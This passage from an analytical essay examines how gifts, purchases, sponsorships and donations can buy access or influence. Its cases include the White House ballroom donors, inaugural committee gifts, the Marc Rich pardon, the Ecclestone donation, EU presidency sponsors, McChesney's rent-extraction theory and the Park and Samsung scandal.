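A president has further protection. Justice Department policy is not to prosecute a sitting president. In *Trump v. United States*, decided five days after *Snyder*, the Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for their use of core constitutional powers such as pardons, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Prosecutors can still charge a former president with taking a bribe and use the public record to show that the official act took place. But they cannot examine the act itself using testimony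 or private records from the president's advisers, who are usually the only people who know whether a gift was discussed.

### Twenty dollars for the staff

The gift rules for agency staff apply regardless of intent. An employee may not accept gifts from anyone who does business with the agency or is regulated by it, except for small gifts within the limits in the table and other listed exceptions, such as gifts from real friends. A tester at the Commerce Department's AI centre who let an AI company buy them a $60 dinner would break the rule even if the dinner had no effect on the test.

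The Minerals Management Service scandal shows that such a rule is useful but does little by itself. The service, part of the Interior Department, collected royalties from companies that drilled on federal land and in federal waters. An office near Denver took the government's share in oil and gas and sold it, so its staff dealt with oil traders every day. In September 2008 the department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported that 19 employees, about a third of that office, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006. The gifts included ski trips, golf, meals and sports tickets. Two employees had accepted them on at least 135 occasions.

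Most of the gifts were fairly small, and Devaney was struck more by how often employees received them than by their value. Some employees thought the ordinary rules did not apply to them because they had to socialise with traders to learn about the market. Devaney's staff also found that the office had changed roughly 120 of about 700 sales contracts after awarding them, nearly always in the companies' favour, which cost taxpayers about $4.4 million. The findings do not link particular gifts to particular changes. Investigators could still establish the violations from expense records and the $20 limit, without proving why anyone had given a gift. The department closed the programme in 2009.

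No such limit applies to the president. For reasons of "protocol and etiquette", the federal ethics rules let the president and vice-president accept any gift, for themselves or their families, as long as they do not solicit it, coerce anyone into giving it or accept it in return for being influenced. The criminal law that stops other officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest does not cover them either. The gift exemption makes sense for a head of state whom strangers send thousands of presents, but it also covers gifts from a company with a merger or a licence waiting for approval. The Constitution forbids presents from foreign governments without the consent of Congress, but the ban does not cover presents from American companies.

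### Giving to a future library

A presidential library is an archive and museum that a private foundation builds with donated money. The foundation often hands part of the library to the National Archives to run, and it can start raising money while the president is still in office. Federal law does not cap the size of gifts, bar them from companies awaiting a government decision or require the foundation to name its donors, although registered lobbyists and their employers must report their own gifts. Since 2001, the House of Representatives has passed several bills that would make foundations disclose their large donors, but none has become law. Barack Obama's foundation voluntarily promised not to take money from lobbyists or foreign nationals while he was president.

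Bill Clinton's pardon of Marc Rich prompted much of this concern. Rich, a commodities trader, had moved to Switzerland before prosecutors charged him in 1983 with evading tens of millions of dollars in taxes and trading with Iran while it held American hostages. Clinton pardoned him on 20 January 2001, his last day in office. Rich's former wife, Denise Rich, had given $450,000 to Clinton's library foundation, more than $1 million to the Democratic Party and about $100,000 to Hillary Clinton's Senate campaign. Marc Rich's lawyer, Jack Quinn, had been Clinton's White House counsel and took the request to the White House, bypassing the Justice Department's usual review of pardons.

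Clinton wrote in *The New York Times* that there was "absolutely no quid pro quo". He said that two tax professors had found no crime in Rich's conduct, the government usually handled similar cases as civil matters, and Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, had asked for the pardon. Those reasons deserve some weight, since Rich had given generously to Israeli causes and Barak did raise the case with Clinton. But Clinton's closest aides opposed the pardon, and the tax professors had relied on facts that Rich's lawyers supplied. Federal prosecutors in New York investigated and brought no charges.

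The gift may have mattered without any bargain. Denise Rich's years of giving had made her a familiar guest, and she could write and speak to the president about her former husband, access that fugitives without such a friend lacked. As interpreted in *Sun-Diamond*, the federal gratuity statute does not cover this kind of influence, and a former president's absolute immunity for pardons, recognized in 2024, would make a case even harder to bring.

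People who merely claim to have influence can also solicit donations to presidential libraries. In 2008 *The Sunday Times* secretly filmed Stephen Payne, a Houston lobbyist who had raised money for George W. Bush, discussing meetings with senior officials for an exiled Central Asian politician. Payne suggested a donation of about $250,000 to Bush's library. The White House denied any connection between library gifts and official access, and there is no evidence that Bush knew about the offer. A secret donor list makes such claims hard to disprove, because nobody outside the foundation can check who gave.

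### The White House ballroom

Trump had the East Wing of the White House demolished in October 2025 to make room for a ballroom, which he said private donors would pay for. Ethics experts and Democrats asked that week whether donors would receive anything in return, according to *With East Wing gone, questions now turn to Trump's ballroom donors* (2025). Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, answered that the same critics would complain if taxpayers were paying, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. However, documents obtained by *The Washington Post* put the cost at about $600 million, with more than half to come from public funds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Records reveal $600M estimate for Trump's ballroom project, with half from taxpayers* (2026).

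Donors pay the Trust for the National Mall, a charity that supports the parkland in central Washington and does not have to disclose its donors. The Trust passes the money to a White House account under President Trump's direct control, according to *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project's summary of the *Post*'s reporting. The main contact on the pledge form is Meredith O'Rourke, Trump's chief campaign fundraiser, who does not work for the government.

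The White House, the National Park Service and the Trust signed the contract behind this arrangement in October 2025. The watchdog group Public Citizen had to sue to get a copy, according to Common Dreams' *'What Are They Hiding?' Trump's Secret Contract for White House Ballroom Revealed*. The contract lets donors stay anonymous and limits the scope of conflict-of-interest reviews, according to Reuters' *Trump ballroom deal shields donor identities, limits conflict safeguards, contract shows*. The charity therefore keeps the donors' names from the public, but the White House has them because its own fundraiser handles the pledges. An arrangement that protected official decisions would disclose the names to the public and hide them from the president.

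The White House named 37 donors to Trump's ballroom without giving amounts. On 15 October 2026 the *Washington Post* published a fuller list from internal fundraising records, which showed 67 donations worth $333 million. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, and Apple each committed $25 million, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25 million for Trump's ballroom, Washington Post reports* (2026). Technology companies and their executives accounted for more than $126 million, or 38 per cent of the total. Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir each committed $10 million, and Amazon and Meta $5 million each. Donors who asked for anonymity, including Nvidia, accounted for at least $77 million.

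The *Post* reports gifts alongside decisions, some of them close in date, but does not tie any gift to a decision. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, personally committed $1 million the day after Trump praised him at a business summit in Japan. Salesforce later made two commitments of $1 million each, and between the two the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $5.6 billion, for which it was the only bidder. But a large supplier has contracts pending with the government most of the time, so a gift on almost any date would fall near one. Tech Oversight Project asserts that the companies gave "fully expecting a return on their investment", but cites no document or witness to support this.

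Nvidia is the best-documented donor because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has answered questions under oath. Two House committees interviewed him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, mostly about chips reaching China. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) collects the relevant passages from CBS News and CNBC. Huang testified that "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team" in October 2025, and that the caller "presented options of what other people have done". Nvidia's board chose the top option, $25 million. Huang said Trump did not ask him personally, and it did not occur to him that the request might be inappropriate. NBC News, citing one unnamed person, identified the caller as O'Rourke.

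At the time, Nvidia needed Trump's permission to sell its better AI chips in China, a market that Huang had valued at about $50 billion. On 8 December 2025, about two months after the request, Trump said the company could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out this sequence to reporters. The committee's Republican chairman has shown less interest. The committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) listed 13 highlights, and none concerned the ballroom.

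Huang says there was "no relationship" between the gift and the export decision. An Nvidia spokesman told the *Post* that the company's support for the country is "independent of any business interests", and a spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke said of the president, "He can't be bought." Huang told senators on 3 December that the company had given "not for President Trump's ballroom, for United States ballroom". That distinction is legally useful because a gift to a public building is not a personal gift to the president.

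The H200 decision has other possible explanations. Trump had agreed a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping, a few weeks earlier, and Huang had argued publicly for months that export limits hurt American companies. According to Huang, Trump first asked for half of Nvidia's revenue from the sales, which would be a surprising demand if he were returning a favour. The gift also came nearly three months after an earlier deal that let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, in China. It could have been thanks for the first decision, a payment towards the second or a way to avoid being the only large technology company that refused to give. The public evidence does not show which.

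As with Paramount's merger, the sums make a business motive plausible. If Nvidia expected $5 billion in profit from Chinese sales (an invented figure), the gift would only need to raise the chance of approval by half a percentage point to pay for itself. Nvidia's request for anonymity is ambiguous. Many charity donors prefer not to be named, often because publicity brings more requests. The company also kept only the amount quiet, since Huang had told reporters in October 2025 that he was "delighted to be part of it", as Rozen and Nellis of Reuters reported.

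In December 2025 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, wrote to donors asking for records of their contacts about the project, including emails, chats, calendar entries and drafts (Blumenthal, 2025, *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Trump Ballroom Donors*). These records could show whether anyone at Nvidia mentioned export licences while the board was deciding how much to give. As a minority-party senator, Blumenthal could not compel anyone to hand them over, but Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

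### Buying from an official's family

A purchase can also contain a gift, because the buyer can overpay:

gift in a purchase = price paid − market value

The size of a gift hidden in a sale is easy to estimate when the thing sold has a clear market price. In 2003 Mitchell Wade, a defence contractor, paid $1.675 million for the California house of Randy Cunningham, a Republican congressman who helped to steer defence contracts. Wade soon sold it for $975,000. The gift was therefore about $700,000, and prosecutors used it as part of the case that sent Cunningham to prison in 2006.

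Art by a beginner has no clear market price. When Hunter Biden, son of President Joe Biden, began to sell his paintings in 2021, the gallery was expected to ask between $75,000 and $500,000 for each. The White House described an arrangement under which the gallery would keep the buyers' names from the artist and officials, so that nobody could win favour by overpaying. The idea was sound, but the gallery's owner told House investigators in 2024 that Biden knew who had bought most of the art by value. One buyer was a Democratic donor whom the president had appointed to an unpaid commission. Nobody has shown that she got the post because of the paintings, or can say whether she overpaid and by how much.

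Even a fair price can benefit the seller. T-Mobile told Democratic lawmakers that it had spent $195,000 at Trump's Washington hotel in the months after April 2018, when it announced a merger that needed his administration's approval. If it paid the normal rate, the formula gives a gift of zero. But a hotel with empty rooms spends very little on an extra guest, so nearly all the money is gain. A second measure fits such cases better:

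seller's gain = price paid − what the sale cost the seller

The second measure overstates the favour if the hotel would have filled the rooms anyway. T-Mobile's executives needed to stay somewhere in Washington, and the company may have chosen this hotel for its location.

World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, is hard to assess by either measure. Trump and his sons launched it in autumn 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East. It sold digital tokens, and creating more of them cost it almost nothing. The tokens gave their holders votes on some company matters but no share of its profits, and buyers could not at first resell them. Once the company had set aside its first $30 million, a Trump family business was entitled to 75 per cent of the net proceeds.

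Sales were slow until November 2024, when Justin Sun, a crypto entrepreneur, bought $30 million of tokens, which put the company past that threshold. He later raised his total to $75 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had been suing Sun for fraud since 2023, and he denied wrongdoing. In February 2025, after Trump took office, the SEC and Sun jointly asked the judge to pause the case. The SEC was dropping or pausing cases against many crypto companies at the time, as Trump had promised the industry in his campaign, so it might well have done the same for Sun even if he had bought nothing.

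Sun appears to have paid the posted price, so the first formula again gives zero. But the only seller set that price, and there was no independent market to check it against. When public trading began in September 2025, the tokens sold for more than ten times what early buyers had paid. By that measure, the Trump family had given Sun a bargain, although World Liberty froze his tokens within days. Market value is also a poor guide here because the price may already have included whatever buyers thought a connection to the president was worth. Some presumably bought the token because his family was selling it.

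The largest known purchase was of shares in World Liberty itself. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, an investment firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million. About $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies. Later in 2025 the administration agreed to let the Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. World Liberty said that Trump had played no part in the sale and that the sale had nothing to do with chips. Trump said he had not known about it. The price valued World Liberty at just over $1 billion when it had little to sell besides its token, so outsiders could not use earnings to judge how much of the $500 million was a gift.

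## Sponsorship of inaugurations and public events

The Emirati-backed firm that bought into World Liberty Financial could at least point to its shares. A company that sponsors a public event can also point to something it received, such as its logo on a banner, seats for its managers or a dinner with the host. This makes sponsorship easier to defend than a gift, because the company can call it marketing, and often it is marketing. One way to test the claim is to compare the price with what similar publicity costs at an event that no powerful official attends:

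part not explained by marketing = price paid − cost of similar publicity elsewhere

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drinks company pays $200,000 to put its name on a garden party at the White House, and that it could get the same crowd and television coverage at a city festival for $80,000. The company could justify $80,000 as marketing. Most of the other $120,000 probably pays for time near the president or the president's goodwill, though some may also be marketing, because a brand can gain customers by appearing at a famous address.

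### What access is worth

Access is the chance to speak to an official, or get the official's attention, that most people with the same interests do not have. It is valuable even to a sponsor who asks for nothing. A president hears from only a few companies in any week, and will probably remember a complaint made over dinner better than one in a briefing paper. The sponsor also learns which adviser matters and what the president dislikes about its industry, and can use both in its registered lobbying. Civil servants and competitors who see its chief executive near the president may assume the company has powerful friends, whether or not it does.

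*The Funding of Political Parties in the United Kingdom* (1998), a report by Britain's official ethics advisers, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, distinguished access from influence. The committee wrote that fund-raising dinners with senior politicians gave credibility to the accusation that money buys access, and that it was "a small step" from there to the public belief that money buys influence. It had no evidence that anyone had bought influence, but thought the belief itself "extremely damaging". In the United States, under the *McDonnell* ruling, a sponsor runs much less legal risk by paying for access than by paying for a decision.

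### Presidential inaugurations

A president-elect appoints an inaugural committee to organise the parade, balls and dinners around the swearing-in. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Inaugural committee reports*, the committee can accept donations of any size, including from companies and trade unions, which may not give directly to a candidate's campaign. It may not take money from foreign nationals. Within 90 days after the ceremony, it must name everyone who gave $200 or more. Registered lobbyists must also report their own gifts, according to the law firm Steptoe. But as The New York Times noted in April 2025, the committee does not have to report how it spent the money.

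The deadline for disclosing the 2025 inaugural donors was 20 April, three months after Trump began signing executive orders. Many companies had announced their gifts by then, but the public had to wait for the full list. The lack of any spending report matters because a committee can raise more than its events cost. Moore (2025) reports in *Trump's Corporate Favor Factory* that inaugural donations were expected to flow to Trump's library non-profit, so companies that thought they were paying for inaugural events may have been funding the library.

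Barack Obama's committee raised about $53 million in 2009, despite limiting itself to $50,000 from any individual, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Donations to the Presidential Inaugural Committee*. Trump's first committee raised $107 million in 2017 and Joe Biden's about $61 million in 2021, according to Channels Television. Trump's second committee reported $239 million in April 2025, more than double the previous record. In an amended filing that July, the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee (2025) reported $246.8 million, or $240.6 million after $6.2 million in refunds.

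About 140 people and companies gave at least $1 million each, and these gifts made up about 60 per cent of the money raised, according to the *New York Times* report carried by Deccan Herald. The Washington Examiner's *Trump sets new record with $239 million raised for inauguration committee* (2025) reports that the largest donor was Pilgrim's, a poultry producer, which gave $5 million. Few people choose a brand of chicken because it sponsored an inauguration, so publicity can explain very little of that gift. The investor Warren Stephens gave $4 million and later became ambassador to Britain, though presidents of both parties have long appointed large donors to desirable embassies.

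Tickets do not explain all the donations either. Eleven days before the ceremony, Smith (2025) reported that the events were full, some donors of more than $1 million were on waiting lists, and others were giving millions without expecting a ticket. Those donors may have been patriotic or generous, but they may also have wanted the president to see their names on the donor list or feared that he would notice their absence.

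Technology companies and their executives gave $35 million, about 15 per cent of the total, and cryptocurrency companies another $15 million, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump*. Its figures do not always separate a company's money from its chief executive's.

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | $1 million |
| Google | $1 million |
| Meta | $1 million |
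| Amazon | $1 million, plus streaming of the ceremony valued at $1 million |
| Apple or its chief executive, Tim Cook | $1 million |
| Elon Musk or his companies, which include xAI | $1 million |
| Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron (chips) | $1 million each |
| Perplexity and C3.AI (AI software) | $1 million each |
| Adobe and Intuit (other software) | $1 million each |
| Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir | $1 million |
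| Uber | $2 million |
| Scale AI (data for training AI models) | $125,000 |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | $50,000 |

Many of the donations in the list are for $1 million. Perplexity, a young search company, gave as much as Google. Companies of such different sizes would be unlikely to give the same amount if each had based its donation on what the publicity was worth to it. The $1 million looks more like a standard fee, which each company paid partly because the others had.

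When Altman announced his gift, he said that Trump would "lead our country into the age of A.I." and that he was eager to support him. Trump said of the technology executives, "They're not going to get anything from me," and added that he did not need money. Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had prime seats in the Capitol Rotunda for the swearing-in, according to the CNN report carried by KVIA. The inaugural committee did not control those seats, because a congressional committee organises and pays for the swearing-in, though Trump's team presumably had a say in the guest list. TikTok's chief executive also attended, although ByteDance gave only a twentieth of what Meta did, so the size of a gift cannot have been the only factor in who came.

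### The anniversary and other favoured projects

Companies kept sponsoring Trump's events after he took office. Amazon and Palantir helped pay for the military parade in Washington in June 2025, which marked the US Army's 250th anniversary and fell on Trump's birthday. Google and Meta sponsored the White House Easter Egg Roll in both 2025 and 2026. Microsoft paid $1 million to sponsor USA House, the American venue at the World Economic Forum. Public Citizen lists these sponsorships but gives no amounts for the parade or the Egg Roll. The donor disclosure requirement in *36 USC 510* applies only to inaugural committees.

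Two bodies raised funds for the 250th anniversary of American independence on 4 July 2026. America250 works with a commission that Congress created in 2016, and the Trump administration launched Freedom 250 alongside it. Both are among the ten projects in *Fifteen companies have contributed to at least three of Trump's pet projects* (2026), a tally by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW). Meta gave to six of the ten. Amazon, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave to four each. Eleven companies gave to three, including Nvidia, Palantir, the arms makers RTX and Lockheed Martin, the tobacco company Altria and the oil company Chevron. Thirteen of the fifteen had met Trump or joined him on a trip or at an event.

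These scores are slightly inflated. The ten projects include MAGA Inc., a political committee that spends on elections, so some of the gifts are ordinary campaign contributions. The projects also include the presidential library, which Meta paid into to settle a lawsuit. The list reaches ten only if the Easter events of 2025 and 2026 count separately, so a company that sponsored both probably scored two.

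The figure of thirteen out of fifteen is weaker evidence than it appears, because CREW does not compare these companies with similar ones that gave nothing. Presidents meet the heads of arms makers and large banks anyway. CREW also points out that all fifteen have business before the government or want something from Trump, but the same is true of nearly every company of that size.

The mixture of projects is better evidence. A marketing department usually chooses events by their audience, and a children's egg hunt, a tank parade and a dinner in a new ballroom draw different audiences. The projects have the president's interest in common. ITT could say that its pledge to the 1972 Republican convention would advertise a new hotel in the host city. Meta would have more trouble giving one commercial reason for six projects, though it could fairly say that large companies support many public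 celebrations and that a 250th anniversary comes only once.

### Bernie Ecclestone's million

In January 1997 Bernie Ecclestone, who controlled the business side of Formula One, gave £1 million to Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition. British law did not limit gifts to parties or require parties to name their donors. Ecclestone was a party donor, not a sponsor, but his gift raised the same question of whether money had bought a meeting.

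Labour's election manifesto promised to ban tobacco advertising. After the party won in May, its health ministers said the ban would extend to sports sponsorship, which brought Formula One about £100 million from tobacco companies. The European Union was drafting a similar law. On 16 October Tony Blair, the new prime minister, met Ecclestone and Max Mosley, who ran the sport's governing body, at Downing Street. On 5 November the government confirmed that it would seek an exemption for Formula One.

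*Did you lie to us Tony?* (Routledge and Castle, 1997) reports that journalists began asking about donations the next day. On the evening of 7 November, Labour asked Sir Patrick Neill, the new chairman of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, for advice. Neill told the party to return the money, and Ecclestone had his cheque by the end of the month, according to *Bernie gets his money back* (1997).

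Blair defended the exemption in the House of Commons on 12 November (Hansard, 1997). He said that all eight other grand prix countries that restricted tobacco sponsorship had made some special arrangement for Formula One, and that 8,000 people worked directly in the sport in Britain. He also said that ministers had taken the decision collectively in early November, not at the October meeting. He accepted that there was "an appearance of conflict of interest", but said in a written answer five days later, also in Hansard, that no actual conflict had arisen for any minister. Abrams (1997) reported in *Blair: 'I think I'm a pretty straight sort of guy'* that he apologised on television for how the government had handled the affair.

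*The transcript of Tony Blair's meeting with Bernie Ecclestone* (BBC News, 1997) reproduces the notes of the meeting that Downing Street published. Mosley warned that races might move to the Far East, and Ecclestone said the sport could not replace its tobacco sponsors. According to the notes, Blair answered, "Don't need persuading about basic case in favour of F1", but said he also supported a ban on tobacco advertisements. He promised only to think about what they had said. The donation does not appear in the notes, but Blair's private secretary typed them up after the scandal broke, partly from memory, and warned that they were incomplete.

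Government papers released in 2008 weakened Blair's defence on the timing of the decision. On 17 October, the day after the meeting, his office asked the public health minister, Tessa Jowell, to look for "a permanent derogation for sport, in particular F1", according to The Independent's *Blair's role in F1 tobacco ban revealed*. Jowell replied with other options, including a longer phase-in. Five days later Blair's office told her he still wanted a permanent exemption. One official warned that critics could call a draft answer to Parliament "disingenuous" because it gave only the later date for the decision. A spokesman for Blair said there was "nothing new here".

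The papers suggest that Blair had made up his mind by the end of the meeting, if not before. They don't show that the donation was the reason. In July, the health secretary had sent Blair a list of options that already included some exemption for Formula One. Ecclestone had also met the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and Italy's prime minister, Romano Prodi, so the head of a rich international sport could evidently meet a head of government without donating £1 million to his party.

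The gift came before the decision, and even before the election, so the case is harder to judge than a payment made while an official is deciding. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a politician's opinions can explain both the gift and the later decision. *Ecclestone explains pounds 1m gift* (1998) quotes a letter to Neill's committee in which Ecclestone gave this kind of explanation, saying he had donated because he admired Blair's leadership and welcomed his promise not to raise the top rate of income tax.

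Ecclestone also made a weaker argument in his letter, that he personally would have gained from an immediate ban because of how he shared television income with the teams. That would mean he argued against his own interest at Downing Street.

The most awkward fact for Labour is that, after the election, it discussed a possible second donation with Ecclestone's representatives. Routledge and Castle put the sum at half a million pounds. Ecclestone denied that there had been a second donation, and party sources said they had only talked about the possibility. Labour never received the money, but a party in government was looking for more money from a man whose sport needed a decision from it. That could affect a minister's judgement without any bargain, and it is difficult to see what evidence could show whether it did.

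Delamothe (1997), in *UK government fails its first test on public health*, argued that the exemption endangered the best chance yet of a Europe-wide ban. The EU did agree a directive in 1998, which gave Formula One extra time instead of a permanent exemption. The EU's court annulled the directive in 2000 for having the wrong legal basis, and a narrower one followed in 2003 (*The impact of the treaty basis on health policy legislation*). The exemption Blair asked for therefore did less lasting harm than its critics feared.

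To address the wider problem, Neill's committee recommended that parties publish donations of £5,000 or more and count sponsorship as a donation. It rejected a limit on the size of gifts. Parliament followed this approach in a 2000 law.

### Sponsors of the EU Council presidency

Every six months a different member state takes over the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers agree EU laws. The presidency chairs meetings, drafts compromises and negotiates with the European Parliament. The EU pays for formal meetings, but the member state pays for informal ministerial meetings and cultural events, and many governments have found sponsors for them. Microsoft sponsored the presidencies of Slovakia, Malta, Estonia and Austria between 2016 and 2018, according to Euronews (2019). Bulgaria's presidency in 2018 had more than 50 sponsors. All of these presidencies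 came before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

In 2019 the consumer group foodwatch complained about Coca-Cola's sponsorship of Romania's presidency of the Council of the EU. The Council replied that sponsorship was a matter for Romania alone. Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, called this maladministration in January 2020. She reasoned that the presidency acts for the whole Council, and that the public cannot be expected to distinguish an informal meeting that a member state pays for from a formal one. Her inquiry concerned the risk to the Council's reputation. She did not examine the Romanian contract or find that any sponsor had influenced a law.

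The Council accepted her recommendation and agreed guidance in June 2021. The guidance advises governments to avoid conflicts of interest and "encourages" them to publish their sponsors' names. A draft from nine days earlier, in a note by the Council of the European Union (2021), asked them to avoid any "actual or perceived" conflict, but the final text omits those three words. The change may matter little, since the final version still requires that sponsorship not "be seen to affect" the Council's decisions.

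In a statement quoted by foodwatch, one of Slovenia's sponsors in 2021 promised to "make the most of the many meetings at the highest EU level" to present its products. In 2024, O'Reilly said in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman encourages Council to assess risks around use of sponsorship* that it was still too hard to find out who the sponsors were and what they gave and gained.

Cyprus, which held the presidency in the first half of 2026, named its main sponsors and what they supplied. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that the telecoms company Cyta provided network services and devices, a marina provided venues, the fuel company EKO filled and cleaned the cars, and Coca-Cola's local bottler supplied water and soft drinks. The government gave them plaques and diplomas afterwards. Supplying bottled water for a few months is cheap advertising for a drinks company, and the savings went to the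 state budget, not to a minister. foodwatch (2026) nevertheless asked Cyprus to cancel the Coca-Cola agreement and publish the contract, and argued that governments should buy such goods and services through public tenders.

Germany held its 2020 presidency of the Council of the EU without sponsors. Ireland, which took over from Cyprus in July 2026, is paying for its main meetings from public funds and allows sponsorship only at the margins. The Irish Presidency's *Guidelines for Sponsorship in Ireland during Ireland's Presidency* allow sponsors to supply goods or services but not cash, and require the government to record any contribution worth more than €5,000 in a public register. Sponsors may not promote products at the event, and the organiser can end the agreement at any time. Sponsors may still display their logos, which should be enough for a company that only wants to advertise.

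## Favour bought and payment demanded

Ireland wrote its sponsorship rules for companies that come forward hoping for some benefit. Other companies pay because an official asks them to, as Nvidia did for the White House ballroom. A company that is asked may be buying a favour or may fear what will happen if it refuses.

In capture, the company seeks a favour, whereas in rent extraction the official acts first by threatening the company. Rent is whatever a company earns above the minimum that would keep it producing.

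### McChesney's beer tax

The law professor Fred McChesney set out the theory of rent extraction in 1987 as an addition to Stigler's account, in which industries buy the regulation they want. McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, illustrates it with a proposed tax of $1 on every six-pack of beer. Brewers could pass some of the tax on to drinkers, but they would sell less beer and keep less of the price. Suppose this would cost them $300 million a year (an invented figure). They would gain by paying members of Congress anything less than that to drop the tax. The tax revenue would go to the Treasury, while the brewers' payments would go to the legislators' campaigns, so a legislator who cares mainly about campaign money does best by proposing the tax and then letting it fail.

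American politicians call such proposals "milker bills" or "fetcher bills". In 1987 Jim Leach, a Republican congressman from Iowa, introduced a bill to curb speculation in financial futures. An Illinois colleague told him it was becoming a fetcher bill, because Chicago's traders would give money to stop it. Leach seems to have meant his bill seriously, so a proposal can bring in money even if its author did not intend it to.

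The same doubt applies to a favourite example of the theory's supporters. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts that Congress told the Federal Trade Commission in 1975 to write a rule on used-car warranties. The commission issued a costly one in 1982, the dealers spent millions seeking relief, and Congress vetoed the rule the same year. But several elections separated the order from the veto, so many of the legislators who may have sold the relief had not made the threat.

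*The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* (Sidak, 1998), a review of McChesney's book, reports that his statistical evidence concerns drug companies, whose share prices fell when Bill Clinton's administration threatened price controls and did not fully recover after the plan collapsed in 1994. McChesney inferred that politicians had extracted some of the companies' wealth. But investors may have expected a later president to try again, which would have lowered share prices even if the companies had paid nobody.

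Sidak accepts most of the theory but asks why companies don't refuse and go to court. A judge may strike down the threatened action, so the threat is worth less than the harm it describes. The upper limit follows the formula for settling a weak lawsuit, plus a term for the clients or investors who may leave before the court rules:

most a company should pay = (chance the threat survives in court × harm) + cost of suing + harm before the ruling

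McChesney opposed limits on campaign contributions, partly because a company that cannot pay has no way to stop the tax. One reply is that legislators who cannot collect contributions have less reason to threaten companies. He also predicted that limits would push companies towards other gifts, such as donations to groups a politician favours or scholarships in the politician's name. Presidents' libraries and building projects now provide informal channels of this kind, much as he predicted.

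### Payments that are both bribery and extortion

An official who threatens harm unless someone pays commits extortion. The difference from bribery matters most to the person who pays, who commits a crime by paying a bribe but is a victim of extortion.

The Hobbs Act, the main US federal law against extortion, blurs the line between that crime and bribery. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Robbery, Extortion, and Bribery in One Place* (2018), it covers one kind of extortion that resembles robbery, through force or fear, and another that resembles bribery, in which an official knowingly takes an improper payment in return for an official act. In *Evans v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the extortion conviction of an elected county commissioner in Georgia who had taken $7,000 in cash from an FBI agent posing as a property developer who wanted land rezoned.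 The jury did not have to find that he had asked for the money, but the Court reasoned that the coercion came from his office. It also noted that the same evidence could support a bribery charge. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the two crimes had always been distinct.

Companies gain little from this overlap. *Third Circuit Weighs in on the Extortion Defense to Bribery* (Yannett, Hecker and Michaels, 2011) explains that defendants rarely raise extortion as a defence to a bribery charge, and even more rarely succeed with it. Officials gain more because the law is more lenient on payments to third parties, as it is with gratuities. When the money goes to someone other than the official, most courts also require proof of a quid pro quo, according to the US Department of Justice's guidance for prosecutors, *Hobbs Act Under Color of Official Right*.

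An outsider who knew everything the two sides said might still be unable to tell a favour from a threat, because the difference depends on what the company could have expected if it had paid nothing. Suppose a minister tells a company that its merger will go through if it gives to a museum. The minister is threatening to withhold approval the company was due if the merger was plainly lawful, but selling a favour if it plainly broke competition law. Most disputed mergers fall somewhere between, and the company may feel both grateful and threatened.

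It still helps to know who made the first approach, though a company may welcome a request because it was looking for an opening. It also helps to know what happened to companies that refused. If they suffered, the threat was real, but if nobody refused there is nothing to observe. Zingales (2017) similarly notes in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* that the most successful Mafia bosses seldom need violence.

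Comparing a company's value before and after a payment is often the best way to tell whether it bought a favour or met a demand. A company worth $100 million that pays $10 million and ends up worth $120 million has probably bought a favour. If an official instead threatened action that would have cut the company's value to $60 million, and paying the $10 million left it worth $90 million, the company only limited its loss.

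### Park, Samsung and the pension fund

South Korean courts had to distinguish favours from demands in the scandal that brought down President Park Geun-hye. The scandal began with a succession problem at Samsung, the country's largest conglomerate, whose chairman had a heart attack in May 2014. Investors expected his son, Lee Jae-yong, to take over, but the family faced a huge inheritance tax bill. One way to secure control was to merge two Samsung companies, Cheil Industries and Samsung C&T. Of the two, Lee held shares only in Cheil, so he would benefit if C&T's owners received fewer Cheil shares in exchange for theirs.

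Park met Lee privately on 15 September 2014 and asked Samsung to take charge of the national equestrian federation. Her friend Choi Soon-sil, who held no public office, had a daughter who rode competitively. In *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP* (2026), which concerned a claim by one of C&T's shareholders, the High Court of England and Wales found that Park and Lee probably also discussed the merger, and that Park gave it her support. The judge, Lord Justice Foxton, did not decide whether she was promised anything in return.

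They met again on 25 July 2015, eight days after shareholders had approved the merger. In August Samsung agreed to pay 21.3 billion won (about $18 million) to a company in Germany that Choi controlled. Samsung spent roughly 7 billion won of this, partly on horses for Choi's daughter, and gave another 1.6 billion won to a winter sports centre that Choi's niece ran. Park's office also had the main business federation collect money for two new foundations under Choi's influence, Mir for culture and K-Sports for sport. More than 50 companies gave a total of 77.4 billion won, of which Samsung gave the most, 20.4 billion.

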